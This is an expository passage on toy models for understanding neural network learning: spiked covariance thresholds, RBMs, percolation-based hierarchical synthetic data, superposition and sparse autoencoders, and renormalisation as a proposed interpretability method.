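A common objection to toy models is that they have a few strong directions and uniform noise, while the variances of real data usually fall off gradually, with no gap between features and noise. Tulinski and colleagues state that their theory assumes a few dominant directions, which is why the financial data suited it.

The detection threshold from the spiked covariance model shows what might change. Suppose direction k has extra variance ρ_k = ρ_1/k. If the threshold αρ² = 1 still applied to each direction separately, a student could detect about

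k = ρ_1 √α

directions, where α is the sample ratio. With ρ_1 = 10, it would find about 10 directions at α = 1 and about 100 at α = 100. Each direction would have a sharp threshold, but the total number would grow smoothly, so the overall loss would show no sudden change. In practice, sampling noise would also mix directions with similar variances. A large model's smooth loss curve therefore neither confirms nor refutes the toy model's thresholds. One has to measure individual features, much as Cagnetta and colleagues measured the loss separately for each context length.

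The difference in depth between RBMs and large models is a more serious concern. Cagnetta and colleagues' prediction requires the network to quickly learn to use all the context within the useful distance. They expect shallow networks to fail at this because the amount of data they need grows too fast with context length. An RBM has only one hidden layer, so it may help predict which correlations are detectable but not how efficiently a deep network uses them.

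Some conclusions depend more than others on the training objective. A language model that predicts the next token maximises the likelihood, as an ideal RBM does, because the probability of a sequence is the product of its next-token probabilities. Each of these is normalised over the vocabulary, so the negative phase can be computed exactly during training, without a Markov chain. Results on slow samplers therefore have no direct counterpart in such models, but those on the early growth of features are more likely to carry over, because the negative phase in an RBM has little effect on the features until the samples condense.

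Planted directions also lack hierarchy. In natural data, a category such as animals contains narrower ones such as dogs, which contain still narrower ones. *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (Brill and Carlson, 2026) proposes synthetic data with this kind of structure. It builds on *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024), which used percolation theory to explain scaling laws.

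Percolation theory studies the clusters that form when one fills the sites of a grid at random. At a critical density, the frequency of clusters of size s is proportional to s^(−5/2), so a cluster of 1,000 sites is about 316 times rarer than one of 100. In high dimensions, the clusters are branching trees with almost no loops.

To create the hierarchy, Brill and Carlson start with separate points and add the links of the tree in random order. Every merger of two groups creates a new hidden variable with a random value, which all the points in the merged group share. A point's label is the sum of its own value and those of all its groups, divided by the square root of the number of terms. Suppose points 1 and 2 merge, points 3 and 4 merge, and then the two pairs merge. The label of point 1 is

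(z_1 + z_12 + z_1234) / √3

Points 1 and 2 share two of their three terms, so their labels have a correlation of 2/3. Points 1 and 3 share only one term, so their labels have a correlation of 1/3. The experimenter knows every variable at every level.

Brill and Carlson trained networks with three blocks of hidden layers to predict each point's label from its position. They used one dataset with a single cluster of 200,000 points and another with many clusters and initially 2 million points. The table gives the share of the labels' variance that each method explained.

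| Method | One cluster | Many clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Copying the nearest neighbour's label | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Neural network | 0.94 | 0.88 |

They then fitted linear probes, which are linear regressions, to predict the hidden variables from the network's activations. These predictions were more accurate than those from the raw positions. The improvement was smaller for variables that covered more points relative to the size of their cluster, perhaps because the positions already reveal the coarse groups. The results showed no clear progression from one layer to the next, so the network did not appear to build the hierarchy step by step.

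These probes are harder to interpret because copying the nearest neighbour's label works about as well as the network and requires no representation of the hierarchy. A network that interpolated between nearby points could contain information about the hidden variables without using that information to compute its answer. Brill and Carlson accept that their evidence is correlational and call for causal interventions. For example, if the network uses a hidden variable, changing the activations along the probe's direction for that variable should change the predicted label by the amount the variable contributes.

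The percolation data show that synthetic data can have hierarchy and power laws. Brill and Carlson's networks learn from labels and have no energy function, so their results do not show that RBMs learn such structure. The data also lack composition, such as the way words make up a sentence. Training an RBM on the positions alone would test whether coarse groups condense before fine ones, as the two-pattern cascade suggests.

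### From superposition to sparse autoencoders

Another toy model has already influenced research on large language models. In 2022, researchers at the AI company Anthropic published *Toy Models of Superposition*, which asked how a network could store more features than it has hidden units. A network with two features and one hidden unit is enough to show the idea. Let each feature be 0 or 1 and set

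h = x_1 − x_2

The network reconstructs the features as max(0, h) and max(0, −h). If only the first is present, h is 1 and the network correctly outputs (1, 0). If only the second is present, h is −1 and the output is (0, 1), also correct. The network fails only when both are present, because h is then 0. This happens in 1% of cases if each feature is independently present 10% of the time, and in 25% if each is present half the time. Sharing a hidden unit therefore works well for sparse features.

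The toy model suggested that single units in a large network would be hard to interpret, but that one could recover the features by looking for a larger set of directions that are rarely active. Sparse autoencoders do this by reconstructing a network's activations from a much wider layer in which only a few units are active at a time. Each unit in that layer is a candidate feature. Brill and Carlson describe sparse autoencoders as successful at extracting interpretable features from large language models, which is in qualitative agreement with the toy model.

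The toy model's simplest assumption about the data, that features are merely sparse, has held up less well. If it were true, a larger autoencoder would learn the same features as a smaller one and add some new ones. Instead, as Brill and Carlson recount, a broad feature often splits into several narrow ones. Sometimes a broad feature stops responding to special cases that get their own features, which researchers call absorption. For example, a feature for animals might stop responding to dogs once the autoencoder has a separate feature for them. Larger autoencoders can also produce features that combine several simpler ones.

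These findings make it doubtful that a network has one correct list of features for an autoencoder to find. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask et al., 2025) expresses the same doubt. RBMs with Gaussian hidden units have a similar ambiguity, except that their alternative sets of features are exactly equivalent. In an autoencoder, the number of hidden units and the sparsity penalty can change which features it learns.

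Researchers have responded by changing both the autoencoders and the toy data. Brill and Carlson cite autoencoders from 2025 that learn features at several levels of generality and still reconstruct the activations well. They also cite a 2026 benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso with synthetic activations that combine superposition, hierarchy and correlated features. Researchers could use Brill and Carlson's percolation data to test whether hierarchy is enough to cause splitting and absorption. If autoencoders trained on the activations of a network that learned those data showed neither problem, hierarchy alone would be an unlikely explanation.

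### Renormalisation as a proposal

If features exist at several levels, researchers need a principled way to move between them. Physicists have one in renormalisation, which removes the fine details of a system and calculates the couplings of what remains. The ring of Ising spins from earlier gives an exact example. Suppose neighbouring spins have coupling β, and one sums the probabilities over every second spin. The remaining spins again form a ring, with a new coupling β′ given by

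tanh β′ = tanh² β

If β = 1, the new coupling is 0.66. Repeating the step gives 0.35 and then 0.11. The coupling gets weaker because the remaining spins are further apart, but their correlations stay exactly the same. In most other systems, such as the two-dimensional Ising model, each step also creates new couplings, including higher-order ones. Physicists then have to discard some of them and estimate the resulting error.

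Greenspan and colleagues argue for a similar approach to neural networks in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026). They hope to describe a network by its coarse features and bound how much the discarded details could change its behaviour. The paper is a research proposal, and the exact result for the Ising ring does not show that the approach will work for a language model.

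It is hard to decide what counts as fine detail in a neural network. Spins on a ring have positions that show which ones to group or remove, but hidden units have no such arrangement, and a direction along which activations vary little may still determine the output in rare but important cases. The percolation data would allow a first test, because the experimenter knows which variables are coarse and which fine. One could remove the fine variables from a trained network's activations, predict an upper bound on the resulting error, and compare it with the actual error on new points. If the error exceeded the bound, the method would have failed even on data designed to suit it.
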